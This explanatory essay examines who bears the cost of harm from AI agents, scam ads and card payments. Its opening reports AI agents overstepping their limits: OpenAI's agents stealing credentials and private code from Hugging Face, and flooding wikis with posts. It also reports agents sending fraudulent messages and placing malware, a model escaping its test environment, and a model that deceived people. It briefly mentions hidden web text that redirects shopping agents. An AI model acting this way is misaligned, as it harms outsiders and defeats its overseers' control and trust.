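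The agents had obtained credentials and some internal data, and had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI also found that they had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. According to the technical report, the safeguards in OpenAI's commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, which would mean that the company monitored its paying customers' agents more carefully than its own.

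Outside researchers discovered another episode. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, a group led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached a dozen more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

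Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own nine days after OpenAI's announcement, according to Obsidian Security, a security company. In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a test, MarketScale reports. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported misconduct by agents running on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to a summary by Aviatrix, a network security company.

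| Incident | Who found it | When outsiders learned of it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (public) | Stolen credentials, internal data and private code |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | Outside researchers | When the researchers published | About 17,000 unwanted posts |
| OpenAI's agents on a dozen other sites | Mostly outside researchers | By 9 September | Unwanted edits, and a user's access key left in a public log |
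| Anthropic's models in security tests | A later review | 30 July | Stolen logins, and malware placed in real code repositories |
| Agents on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AI Security Institute | August | Fraudulent messages to people who maintain software, and attempted break-ins |

Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) is the source for the details of Anthropic's incidents. It also reports that both companies had deliberately relaxed their safeguards for the tests.

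By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations that its agents had overstepped on their websites. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that four of them were Australian government bodies. OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, roughly enough to fill 50,000 one-terabyte laptops, and expected this to take months.

On the same day, Mills (2026) gave a far higher total in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an independent evaluator would consider problematic. Some happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The total includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

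That wording doesn't rule out harm that nobody has noticed yet, and Mills gives no count of the incidents that did cause harm. The total is also less surprising given that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests. If there were 500,000 runs, 10,000 incidents would be a rate of 2%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of one experiment, although Anthropic had designed the task so that the model couldn't solve it any other way.

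Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, argues in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026) that companies pressed on with agents despite the warnings because agents use far more tokens than chatbots and so bring in more revenue. This may well explain why companies are so keen to develop agents, but not why OpenAI let the test run on after 27 June, since no customer was paying for those tokens. Stopping would have meant losing research time, which a company racing to release its next model may value as much as fees. Here too, the harm fell on people who had never been the company's customers.

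### Releases, research time and abilities given up

Providers also held back products in 2026. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, who heads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision seems to have cost it only weeks of sales from a newer model.

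OpenAI also paused research twice. In August it stopped some of its training for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the most advanced training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic also paused some training.

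Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

Moonshot had a practical reason to act during training. In November it published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. A company can't close the account of someone who runs the model on their own computer, and may never learn what they use it for. Most of the steps Anthropic and OpenAI take with API customers are impossible for such copies, so Moonshot had to build any protection it wanted into the model before release.

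### Why the companies held back

A company might do these things to protect its reputation, to avoid lawsuits, to head off regulation or because its leaders believe they are right. OpenAI would also have had some commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, even with no concern for outsiders. A model that deceives its users and strays from its tasks is a bad product, and its paying customers can switch to a competitor.

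The timing is also consistent with concern about reputation and liability. News of the decision came two days after Mills's report, while OpenAI was still telling organizations what its agents had done to them. In July, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* had already predicted questions about liability. The decision is consistent with conviction as well, since the company's stated reason was its own safety standard. But the company gave up fairly little by making it, so the decision is weak evidence for any strong motive.

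The pauses are a little more informative because we can compare them with an earlier decision. In June, before any publicity, staff saw signs that agents were misusing an internal service but let the test continue. In September, after the Hugging Face intrusion had become public, a model's limited internet access was enough for OpenAI to stop its most advanced training for eleven days. Publicity probably contributed to the change, but OpenAI had also learned how much damage its agents could do, and it faced more legal risk than before. Someone who sincerely cared about safety might have made both decisions if they had underestimated the danger in June.

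The record contains less evidence of fear of regulation. Marcus complained in late September that the US government had opened no investigation and made no statement. Mills reports that leading AI executives asked for stronger federal and international rules after the July intrusion. Companies sometimes ask for regulation in the hope of shaping it, so fear of it may still have been a motive, but an imminent US crackdown can't have been the main pressure.

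Moonshot's decision to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability is the best candidate for one made out of conviction rather than self-interest. Keeping customers happy doesn't explain it, because the likely victims of a hacking model are outsiders and some customers would have preferred the stronger version for defending their own systems. A lawsuit would also be difficult, because a victim would have to show which model the attacker had used. However, Moonshot announced the decision, and a reputation for caution could help a Chinese company sell to wary foreign customers or avoid restrictions abroad. Moonshot also left most of the improvement in hacking ability in place.

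Anthropic's warning to investors that enforcement could reduce revenue doesn't show that it has, because companies have a legal reason to list anything in an S-1 that might hurt their growth. A falling share of revenue from customers who break the rules would be more persuasive, if Anthropic repeats that estimate in later filings. But the share could fall either because the company had removed these customers or because it had become worse at recognizing them.

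The motives would be easier to tell apart in cases where a company expects nobody to find out what it does. A company worried only about its reputation would neglect problems that outsiders can't see. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki suggests this motive, although its staff may have thought that spam on a dormant website was too minor to announce. Records of what they knew at the time and why they kept quiet could settle the question.

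## Meta's internal documents on revenue from scam advertisements

Anthropic's S-1 disclosed the revenue that rule-breaking customers bring in. For Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, much about the cost of enforcing the rules is public too. In late 2025, the news agency Reuters published a series of investigations based on internal documents in which Meta's staff weighed the revenue from scam advertisements against the cost of stopping them. The series won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints it.

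### What Meta's staff calculated

Late in 2024, Meta staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. A narrower group of "higher risk" ads, which showed clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year, and users saw roughly 15 billion of them a day.

Meta's software estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. Meta banned an advertiser only if that estimate was at least 95%. Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more, a policy that staff called "penalty bids".

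In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted questionable advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake counted towards the limit.

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. In a November 2024 document, staff wrote that the scam ads with the highest legal risk earned Meta $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. According to the document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent.

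### The share of harm these figures imply

Meta's staff had put a number on each part of the removal condition.

| Part of the condition | Internal estimate |
|---|---|
| Fees given up | $7 billion a year from high-risk scam ads |
| Cost of removal | About $2 billion to verify every advertiser's identity |
| Harm that comes back to Meta | Fines of up to $1 billion |
| The same, if Europe and Britain made Meta liable for users' scam losses | Up to $9.3 billion |

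If Meta paid the full $1 billion in fines every year, it would still lose only $1 for every $7 it earned from high-risk ads. Even if removing those ads cost nothing, fines would have to be seven times as large before Meta would save money by removing them, regardless of how much harm the ads did.

Expressing this as a share of harm requires an estimate of the harm, and estimates vary widely. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that scams in the United States cost $119 billion, compared with the $16 billion reported to the FBI. Meta's safety staff thought its platforms played a part in a third of successful US scams. A third of $119 billion is about $40 billion, which would put the tipping point at 17.5% and the share Meta bears through fines at 2.5%. On the FBI figure, the harm would be about $5 billion, and removing the ads would cost Meta more than it saved even if Meta bore all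 of the harm. These percentages are very rough, because the revenue is worldwide while the harm is American and includes scams that used no ads.

The $7 billion probably overstates what Meta would lose. Meta sells ads by auction, so when it removes a scammer, the next bidder takes the space. If replacements paid 90% as much, Meta would lose only $0.7 billion, and the threat of a $1 billion fine would be enough to justify removing the scammers. Executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That 2.8-point cut is about 19 times the 0.15% limit, which makes sense if they expected other ads to fill most of the space, or if the limit was loose. But staff also estimated that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8% of revenue, or $7.9 billion a year at 2024 levels, so they can't have expected replacements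 to make up for all the lost revenue.

### Why require 95% certainty?

A threshold balances two mistakes. Let p be the chance that a suspect is a fraudster, W the cost of banning an honest advertiser and L the cost of leaving a fraudster in place. A ban is the better choice when

p·L > (1 − p)·W, or p > W/(W + L)

A 95% threshold is therefore right if a wrongful ban does 19 times as much damage as a missed fraudster. That ratio isn't absurd, because a ban can cut a small business off from most of its customers, and software is likely to misjudge new businesses with no track record. In 2022, Meta found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Banning every newly active advertiser would have stopped a lot of fraud, but 30% of the bans would have been mistakes.

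A platform that bears little of the harm from fraud might also choose the same threshold. If a wrongful ban and a missed fraudster each cost $1,000, the threshold should be 50%. But a platform that bears the full cost of a wrongful ban and only $53 of the cost of a missed fraudster will choose 95%. Outsiders who know only the threshold can't tell whether the platform is protecting honest advertisers or its own revenue.

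The amount of fraud the threshold lets through depends on how many suspects fall below it. Suppose a platform has 1,000 suspects, of whom 100 each have a 97% chance of being fraudsters and 900 each have a 70% chance. At a 95% threshold, the platform bans the first 100, catching 97 fraudsters and wrongly banning three honest businesses, but leaves another 630 fraudsters active. Banning everyone would catch those 630 too, but would wrongly ban 270 more honest businesses.

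Instead of banning a suspected advertiser or doing nothing, a platform can hold its ads until the advertiser proves its identity. This would delay an honest business but not ruin it, so a much lower threshold makes sense than for a ban. An outside company told Meta that such checks would cost at least $20 per advertiser. At that price, checking the 900 would cost $18,000, or about $29 per fraudster if every fraudster failed. Some would pass, since consultants hired by Meta found that Chinese advertisers were using AI to forge documents.

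Meta chose penalty bids as its middle option. They should reduce the number of scam ads, but they also raise the fee on each one that still runs. In the earlier example, raising the fee from $0.30 to $0.40 would move the tipping point from 15% to 20%. Penalty bids probably favour the scammers who take the most from each victim, because those scammers can best afford the higher price. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, which would mean the policy did more than charge scammers a higher price.

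Meta also tolerated more strikes against large advertisers than small ones. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes without being blocked. A large account runs more ads, so it will collect more strikes even if the same share of its ads break the rules. But the removal condition also predicts this gap for a platform below its tipping point, where each extra scam ad adds to profit and the biggest offenders are the most valuable.

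### Enforcement in China and Taiwan

Meta caught more scams when it assigned a team to the problem. Its sales to Chinese advertisers reached $18.4 billion in 2024, and staff calculated that 19% came from ads for scams and other banned content. The team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. According to Fortune (2025), Meta also reinstated 4,000 smaller Chinese advertising agencies that it had suspended, and about half of the revenue they brought in came from ads that broke Meta's rules.

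In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million worth of prohibited ads in a month. Most of the spending came through large agencies whose ads Meta didn't take down until a person had reviewed them. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish these agencies, another replied that it wouldn't, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads.

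Taiwan's regulators told Meta to verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for each scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Ads that broke Meta's rules had earned it about $342 million a year in Taiwan, so fines on 1,900 ads would have equalled a year of that revenue. Staff calculated that refusing would lead to fines larger than Meta's profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam ads fell by 96%, although the ministry had also introduced its own detection system and a reporting site. It fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, so the threat of fines probably had more effect than the fines themselves.

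However, Meta's systems showed the ads blocked in Taiwan more often to people in other countries, which moved some of the harm there and recovered much of the lost revenue.

### Meta's reply

Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He said Meta had made the estimate to check its planned spending on fighting fraud, and had gone ahead with that spending. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that Meta had no policy of acting only when forced. He said the special team on China was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

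Stone argued that Meta fights scams because neither users nor legitimate advertisers want them. He said that by November 2025 Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content that year, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. In *Meta Is Sued Over Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*, another spokesperson says Meta removed 159 million scam ads over the full year, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

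Meta again stopped verifying new Chinese agencies, began paying agencies less if they brought in too many bad ads, and put its programme for recommended agencies under review. Verified advertisers brought in 70% of its revenue by the end of 2025, up from 55% in 2024. But Meta cancelled a plan to announce that it would verify all advertisers.

Meta's removal figures, like Anthropic's ban counts, don't measure how much the company missed. The fall in user reports is better evidence, but users may also have stopped bothering to report scams. In 2023, staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

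Outside checks can mislead too. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of ads for scams, so Meta staff ran the same searches and deleted what they found. Stone pointed out that this also removed the ads from Meta's platforms. But regulators could then learn little from those searches about scams that used other words.

### Lawsuits and regulators

Section 230, a US law, generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes a court's reasoning that if Meta's tools contributed materially to what made an ad illegal, Meta had helped to provide the ad, in which case the protection would not apply. The court allowed claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding fraud to proceed. Horwitz had earlier placed test ads promising an implausible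 10% return a week, and Meta's AI had suggested new versions, including one that offered "a steady weekly income with our proven system".

Other plaintiffs have been less successful. In March, a judge dismissed a suit over fake investment ads because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create the ads, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*. The dismissal allowed them to try again. Another suit, over Meta's AI tools, failed because federal securities law barred the claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*.

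In *Calise v. Meta*, users base their claims on Meta's terms of service, which promise "appropriate action" against harmful content. A judge let their contract claims proceed in September 2025, and Meta appealed. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports Meta's argument that the terms don't promise to shield users from all misleading content. In *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*, Goldman objects that an earlier ruling in the case lets plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by relabelling a complaint about other people's content as a breach of duty. If the users win, platforms may respond by promising less in their terms.

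The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. The same month, the European Commission said it had formally asked Meta how it manages scam ads. Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May 2026, and its complaint cites the limits on lost revenue, according to The Star's *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (2026).

Rhode Island followed with a lawsuit on 22 October. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a penalty for each violation, refunds for consumers, a court-appointed monitor and the return of Meta's profits from the ads. Taking back the profits would affect the other side of the removal condition, since a platform that expects to lose its fees has less reason to protect them.

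State lawsuits can cost Meta far more than the $1 billion it expected. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims about harm to children, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's *Attorney General Neronha, coalition announce largest Big Tech settlement in history* (2026). A settlement of that size over scams would equal almost two and a half years of Meta's revenue from high-risk ads.

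### From advertisers to AI agents

Companies that host AI agents also have to decide how certain to be before they ban someone. When an API provider bans a developer, the ban affects the developer's users too, which justifies a high threshold for bans, but not for identity checks or temporary limits on what an agent can do. An AI company could also cap how much revenue it is willing to lose to enforcement, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out without a leak.

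Scam ads harm Meta's own users, who can leave, but few seem to. *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (Rijo, 2026) describes an internal memo according to which users distrusted Meta but kept logging in, while its quarterly ad revenue rose 27% to $59.36 billion. AI companies can expect even less pressure from users leaving when their agents harm people who aren't users.

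Scam advertisers pay Meta directly, just as a fraudster who builds an agent pays the API provider. But when an attacker hijacks an agent or the agent malfunctions, the paying customer may also be a victim and want the platform to step in. Meta's experience is therefore a better guide to fraud by paying customers than to hijacked or faulty agents.

Outsiders can also inspect ads more easily than an agent's private emails and transactions. When Meta removes an ad, it can auction the space again, but an API provider can resell the computing power a banned customer used only when supply is short.

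The law may treat API providers differently from marketplaces that only list other people's agents. An API provider's model writes the agent's messages, so the argument that overcame Section 230 in the case about Meta's AI tools could apply even more strongly to the provider. A marketplace is more like an app store. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in September 2026 a judge dismissed a suit over cryptocurrency scams in Google's Play Store because of Section 230, though the plaintiffs may try again. If courts extend that reasoning to agents, a marketplace could avoid liability by staying out of how sellers build and run their agents, but it would then know less about what those agents do.

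## Card payments and shopping agents, where intermediaries bear some losses

Someone who loses money to a scam advertisement seldom gets it back from the company that ran the ad, but someone who pays by card often gets a refund from a business that handled the sale. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard earn by volume, as Meta does, but consumer law and the networks' own rules shift much of the loss to banks and merchants. AI agents have begun to shop with cards, and these rules fit their purchases less well.

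### One disputed $100 purchase

A card payment passes through three companies. The issuer is the bank that gave the shopper the card. The acquirer is the bank or payment company that collects money for the merchant. The network connects the two and writes rules that both must follow.

When a shopper pays $100 online, the merchant receives slightly less, because each company handling the payment takes a fee. The issuer's fee, called interchange, is usually the largest, and the network's is small. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026) lists two of Visa's fees on domestic online purchases in Canada: 1.95 cents for access to the network, and 0.015% of the price for services such as address checks. Together they come to about 3.5 cents on a $100 purchase.

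If the goods never arrive, the shopper complains to the issuer. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, explains that US law requires a credit card issuer to investigate and credit the shopper's account. The issuer recovers the $100 from the acquirer through a chargeback, a forced reversal of the payment, and the acquirer takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the chargeback with evidence such as a delivery receipt. If it fails, it loses the $100 and often pays the acquirer a dispute fee. If the merchant has gone bankrupt or disappeared, the acquirer usually bears the loss. If a thief used the card and the merchant had run an extra identity check, the issuer usually bears it. Visa pays none of the $100 in any of these cases.

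Acquirers therefore have good reason to vet merchants before signing them up. If an acquirer keeps $0.30 of each $100 sale, a merchant that vanishes and leaves 100 unpaid refunds costs it $10,000, which is what it earns on about 33,000 sales. But a merchant that stays in business and pays its own refunds costs the acquirer little, even if many customers complain. The card networks have separate rules for merchants that draw many complaints.

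### When disputes pass the network's limit

Each month, Visa (2025) adds up a merchant's fraud reports and disputes on purchases made without a physical card, and divides the total by the number of settled transactions. Since 1 April 2026, the limit on this ratio in the United States, Canada, Europe and Asia-Pacific has been 1.5%, down from 2.2%. It applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 reports and disputes in the month. A merchant over the limit has to introduce controls, and PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025) lists a charge of $8 for each report or dispute.

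A merchant with 100,000 sales and 1,600 disputes has a ratio of 1.6%, so it owes $12,800 for the month on top of the refunds, or about 13 cents per sale. A merchant with 50,000 sales and 1,400 disputes has a higher ratio, 2.8%, but owes nothing because it is below the minimum. A small enough merchant can stay below the minimum even if every sale is fraudulent.

Visa narrows this gap by also measuring each acquirer across all its merchants. An acquirer pays $4 per report or dispute once its overall ratio reaches 0.5%, and $8 once it reaches 0.7%. If the ratio is 0.6%, a small merchant with 1,000 disputes adds $4,000 to the acquirer's monthly bill, which may well be more than the acquirer earns from that merchant.

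Mastercard's limit is also 1.5%, but it takes effect at a much lower minimum of 100 chargebacks a month, with a second level at 300 chargebacks and 3%, according to TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs*. The penalty depends on how many months the merchant has been over the limit. Goodwin adds that acquirers may drop merchants whose chargeback rates stay high, and a merchant that no acquirer will serve can't take cards.

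Card networks also earn money from disputes and risky merchants. Visa charges $8 on a disputed purchase, far more than the few cents it earns on an ordinary one. Mastercard has introduced fees for merchants in high-risk businesses, which add up to 12 cents on a $100 sale. Like Meta's penalty bids, these charges bring in more money from the riskiest customers. Unlike Meta's system, card payments also let cardholders get their money back, at the expense of companies that can screen merchants. US law is part of the reason, since an issuer that had to refund its customers would bear the loss if the network's rules didn't pass it on.

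### How agents show who they are and what the shopper wanted

An agent's purchase can look like fraud to the systems that protect card payments. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that the standard identity check for online purchases uses signs such as the buyer's location and typing rhythm. An agent running in a data centre has no typing rhythm, so the system may ask for a code sent by text message, which the agent can't receive. Payment and AI companies have designed several ways around this.

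Visa requires companies that offer shopping agents to register with it. Under its Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa launched in October 2025, an agent sends the merchant three signed pieces of data. One proves that the network has approved the agent, another links the agent to the shopper, and the third secures the payment details. Shoppers consent with a passkey, a login stored on their device, and Visa links each purchase to a verified user and that user's instruction. More than 30 European issuers were taking part by July.

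Mastercard gives the agent a token that replaces the card number and works only for that agent and that user. It keeps the shopper's instructions in a separate record called Verifiable Intent. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, describes a version released in September that lets cardholders cap an agent's spending, limit the agent to certain shops or require approval before checkout.

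Google's Agent Payments Protocol focuses on consent. It uses two signed documents, an Intent Mandate that records what the shopper asked for and a Cart Mandate that records the basket the agent put together. The signatures are meant to expose tampering, such as hidden text on a web page that tricks the agent into buying something else.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe built the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT. Stripe issues a token that is valid for one merchant and one total, so the AI model never sees the card details. According to tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026), the shop remains the "merchant of record", or official seller, so chargebacks go to the shop, not OpenAI.

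The usual card fees apply to an agent's purchase. The issuer earns interchange, the network earns a few cents, and the acquirer, or Stripe acting as one, charges the merchant for processing. When OpenAI launched checkout in ChatGPT, it said merchants would pay it a small fee on each completed purchase. Google's protocol is an open standard that other companies can use, so Google doesn't necessarily earn anything from a purchase made with it. The card fees, OpenAI's fee, and the token charges that the model's provider earns while the agent compares products are all volume fees.

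### When the agent buys the wrong thing

FBT Gibbons gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. Suppose it cost $100 instead of $50. The card was valid, the agent was genuine, and the merchant shipped what the agent ordered.

If the shopper had set a limit of $60, the records would show that the agent broke it, and Visa's protocol should have rejected the payment. If the shopper only said "buy a new filter", the records show a vague instruction and an agent that interpreted it badly. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. No shopper can list every condition in advance, and Hadfield and Koh describe the same difficulty for the designers of agents.

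Who pays depends mostly on how the agent paid.

| Payment | Shopper's claim to a refund | Who is likely to bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Can dispute goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed | The merchant, if the dispute succeeds |
| Debit card | Weak, because the law presumes that the shopper authorized the purchase | The shopper |
| American Express, with a registered agent | The company has promised to cover mistaken purchases | American Express |
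| Stablecoin, a digital token tied to a currency such as the dollar | No right to reverse the payment | The shopper |

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 governs debit card payments. Goodwin reads it to mean that a shopper who gives an agent the means to pay has authorized its payments, even those that go beyond the shopper's instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US banks, says it is uncertain how the law applies to agents. Credit card law gives shoppers more room to dispute charges, but it can be unfair to merchants. A shopper who just dislikes the agent's choice has reason to describe it as a failed delivery, and the merchant may pay for a mistake it had no part in. Large merchants can negotiate contracts that pass this risk to the agent's provider, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power.

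Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to TinyFish's newsletter article *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*. The same rules require the agent's provider to obtain clear instructions and apply controls, but it is unclear who pays when the provider does this badly. FBT Gibbons found no provisions on agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules. When Sataua asked Mastercard who would be responsible for a wrong purchase, the company pointed to its record of the shopper's instructions and didn't name anyone.

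TinyFish also found that neither network's public guides had a dispute category for agents' mistakes or a place to submit the shopper's instructions. Goodwin notes that a provider following the network's rules will probably avoid network fines, but its users can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding their instructions. No statute settles these claims, so courts must decide them case by case. Worldpay, a payment processor, likewise describes the division of losses beyond plain fraud as largely unresolved in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)).

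The shopper or the merchant usually bears the loss, and neither can fix the agent. The provider can, but the card rules give it little financial reason to. Chargebacks work fairly well against dishonest merchants because the acquirer that signed them up may have to pay, but no company has an equivalent duty to pay for a careless agent.

American Express comes closest to covering agents' mistakes, through a promise reported in The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. A company that covers these mistakes has reason to be selective about which agents it registers. Coverage may also win customers. In a survey that the payments company ACI Worldwide commissioned, only 7% of British and American fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions they had set. Competition for the other 93% might persuade more companies to offer refunds,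 though these shoppers may prefer to make the final choice themselves.

### A model of platform liability

If courts or lawmakers did make platforms pay, they would have to decide how much. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that connects users with sellers, some safe and some harmful. The platform can't tell them apart at first, and it charges every seller the same fee per interaction. Harmful sellers gain more from each interaction than safe ones, but they do so much damage that society would be better off without them. The platform can pay to investigate sellers and block the harmful ones it finds, and each further improvement in detection costs more than the last. Users join for free and don't choose which sellers they deal with, as with ads on a social network.

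Some invented numbers show how the model works. Every harmful event costs the victim $100.

| | Safe seller | Harmful seller |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's gain per interaction, before fees | $20 | $40 |
| Chance of harm | 10% | 50% |
| Average harm | $10 | $50 |
| Net value to society | $10 | −$10 |

Suppose sellers can't pay damages because they are too small or have already disappeared. The highest fee that safe sellers will pay is $20, so the platform charges that, and harmful sellers pay it too. If the platform isn't liable either, blocking a harmful seller costs it $20 per interaction and gains it nothing, so it doesn't investigate any sellers.

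Now let a court make the platform pay an amount w for each harmful event. If θ is the chance of harm, d the damage, p the fee and α the seller's gain, then for each harmful interaction blocked:

platform's gain = θ·w − p

society's gain = θ·d − α

Detection gains society $50 − $40 = $10. The platform gains half of its liability, w, minus the $20 fee, so it gains only if w exceeds $40. At w = $60 it gains $30 − $20 = $10, the same as society, so it investigates as much as it should. At full liability, w = $100, it gains $50 − $20 = $30, so it will spend up to $30 on detection to prevent a net loss to society of $10.

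Full liability makes the platform too willing to block sellers because the platform ignores what the blocked seller loses. The harmful seller was making $20 per interaction after the fee, and Hua and Spier count that profit as part of social welfare. This is reasonable for a careless seller of useful goods, but less so for a thief. If the fraudster's profit is not counted, society's gain from blocking rises to $30 and full liability is exactly right. The argument for partial liability is therefore weakest for agents built to defraud people.

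The simpler rule from earlier, that the platform's share of the harm should equal its share of the value, gives 50% here, not 60%. At 50%, the platform gains from removing a known offender, but it gains only $5 from each block while society gains $10, so it searches too little for unknown offenders.

The results change when sellers can pay some of the damages themselves. If each seller owes $60 per harmful event, a harmful seller expects to pay $30 and a safe one $6. A harmful seller will pay a fee of at most $10, while a safe one will pay up to $14. The platform can therefore keep harmful sellers out by charging $14, without investigating anyone. If one seller in ten is harmful, this also earns the platform more than charging everyone $10, so platform liability is unnecessary. Platform liability matters most when the people who do the harm can't be made to pay, which is common online because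 sellers can be anonymous or overseas.

Platforms also need less liability when users decide whether to buy, because bad products then reduce the marketplace's revenue, much as in Teh's model. If buyers can see how carefully the platform checks sellers and account for all of the harm, liability serves no purpose. If they account for only half of the harm, the best liability in this example falls from $60 to $20. If they can't see how careful the platform is, some liability helps even when they understand the risks perfectly. Shoppers who let an agent choose the seller are probably closer to this last group, and harm to outsiders doesn't affect what a buyer will pay.

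The basic model assumes that going to court costs nothing. Extensions add legal costs, which can discourage victims from suing and so justify more liability, although very high costs can make lawsuits not worth having. Competition between platforms can reduce the best level of liability. The model doesn't estimate these effects for real platforms, so a court couldn't use it to decide whether a platform's share should be 20% or 80%. It does undermine the case for no platform liability when sellers can't pay and the victims are outsiders. Spier and Van Loo (2024) reach a similar conclusion after reviewing legal and economic research, and argue that economics doesn't justify a broad legal shield for platforms.

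### Would liability shut out newcomers?

A platform that has to pay for harm may reject anyone who looks risky, including honest newcomers. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Should Be Held Partially Responsible for Third Party Sellers* (2019) generally favours liability but acknowledges this danger. It also warns that buyers could extort sellers by threatening to report nonexistent defects.

Hua and Spier consider a platform that sometimes blocks safe sellers by mistake. They find that it investigates less than it would if it made no mistakes, because each one costs it a fee, and that the best level of liability is the same or higher. In the example above, with liability of $60, wrongly blocking a safe seller costs the platform its $20 fee minus $6 in expected damages, or $14. Society loses only $10, so the platform has more than enough reason to avoid such mistakes.

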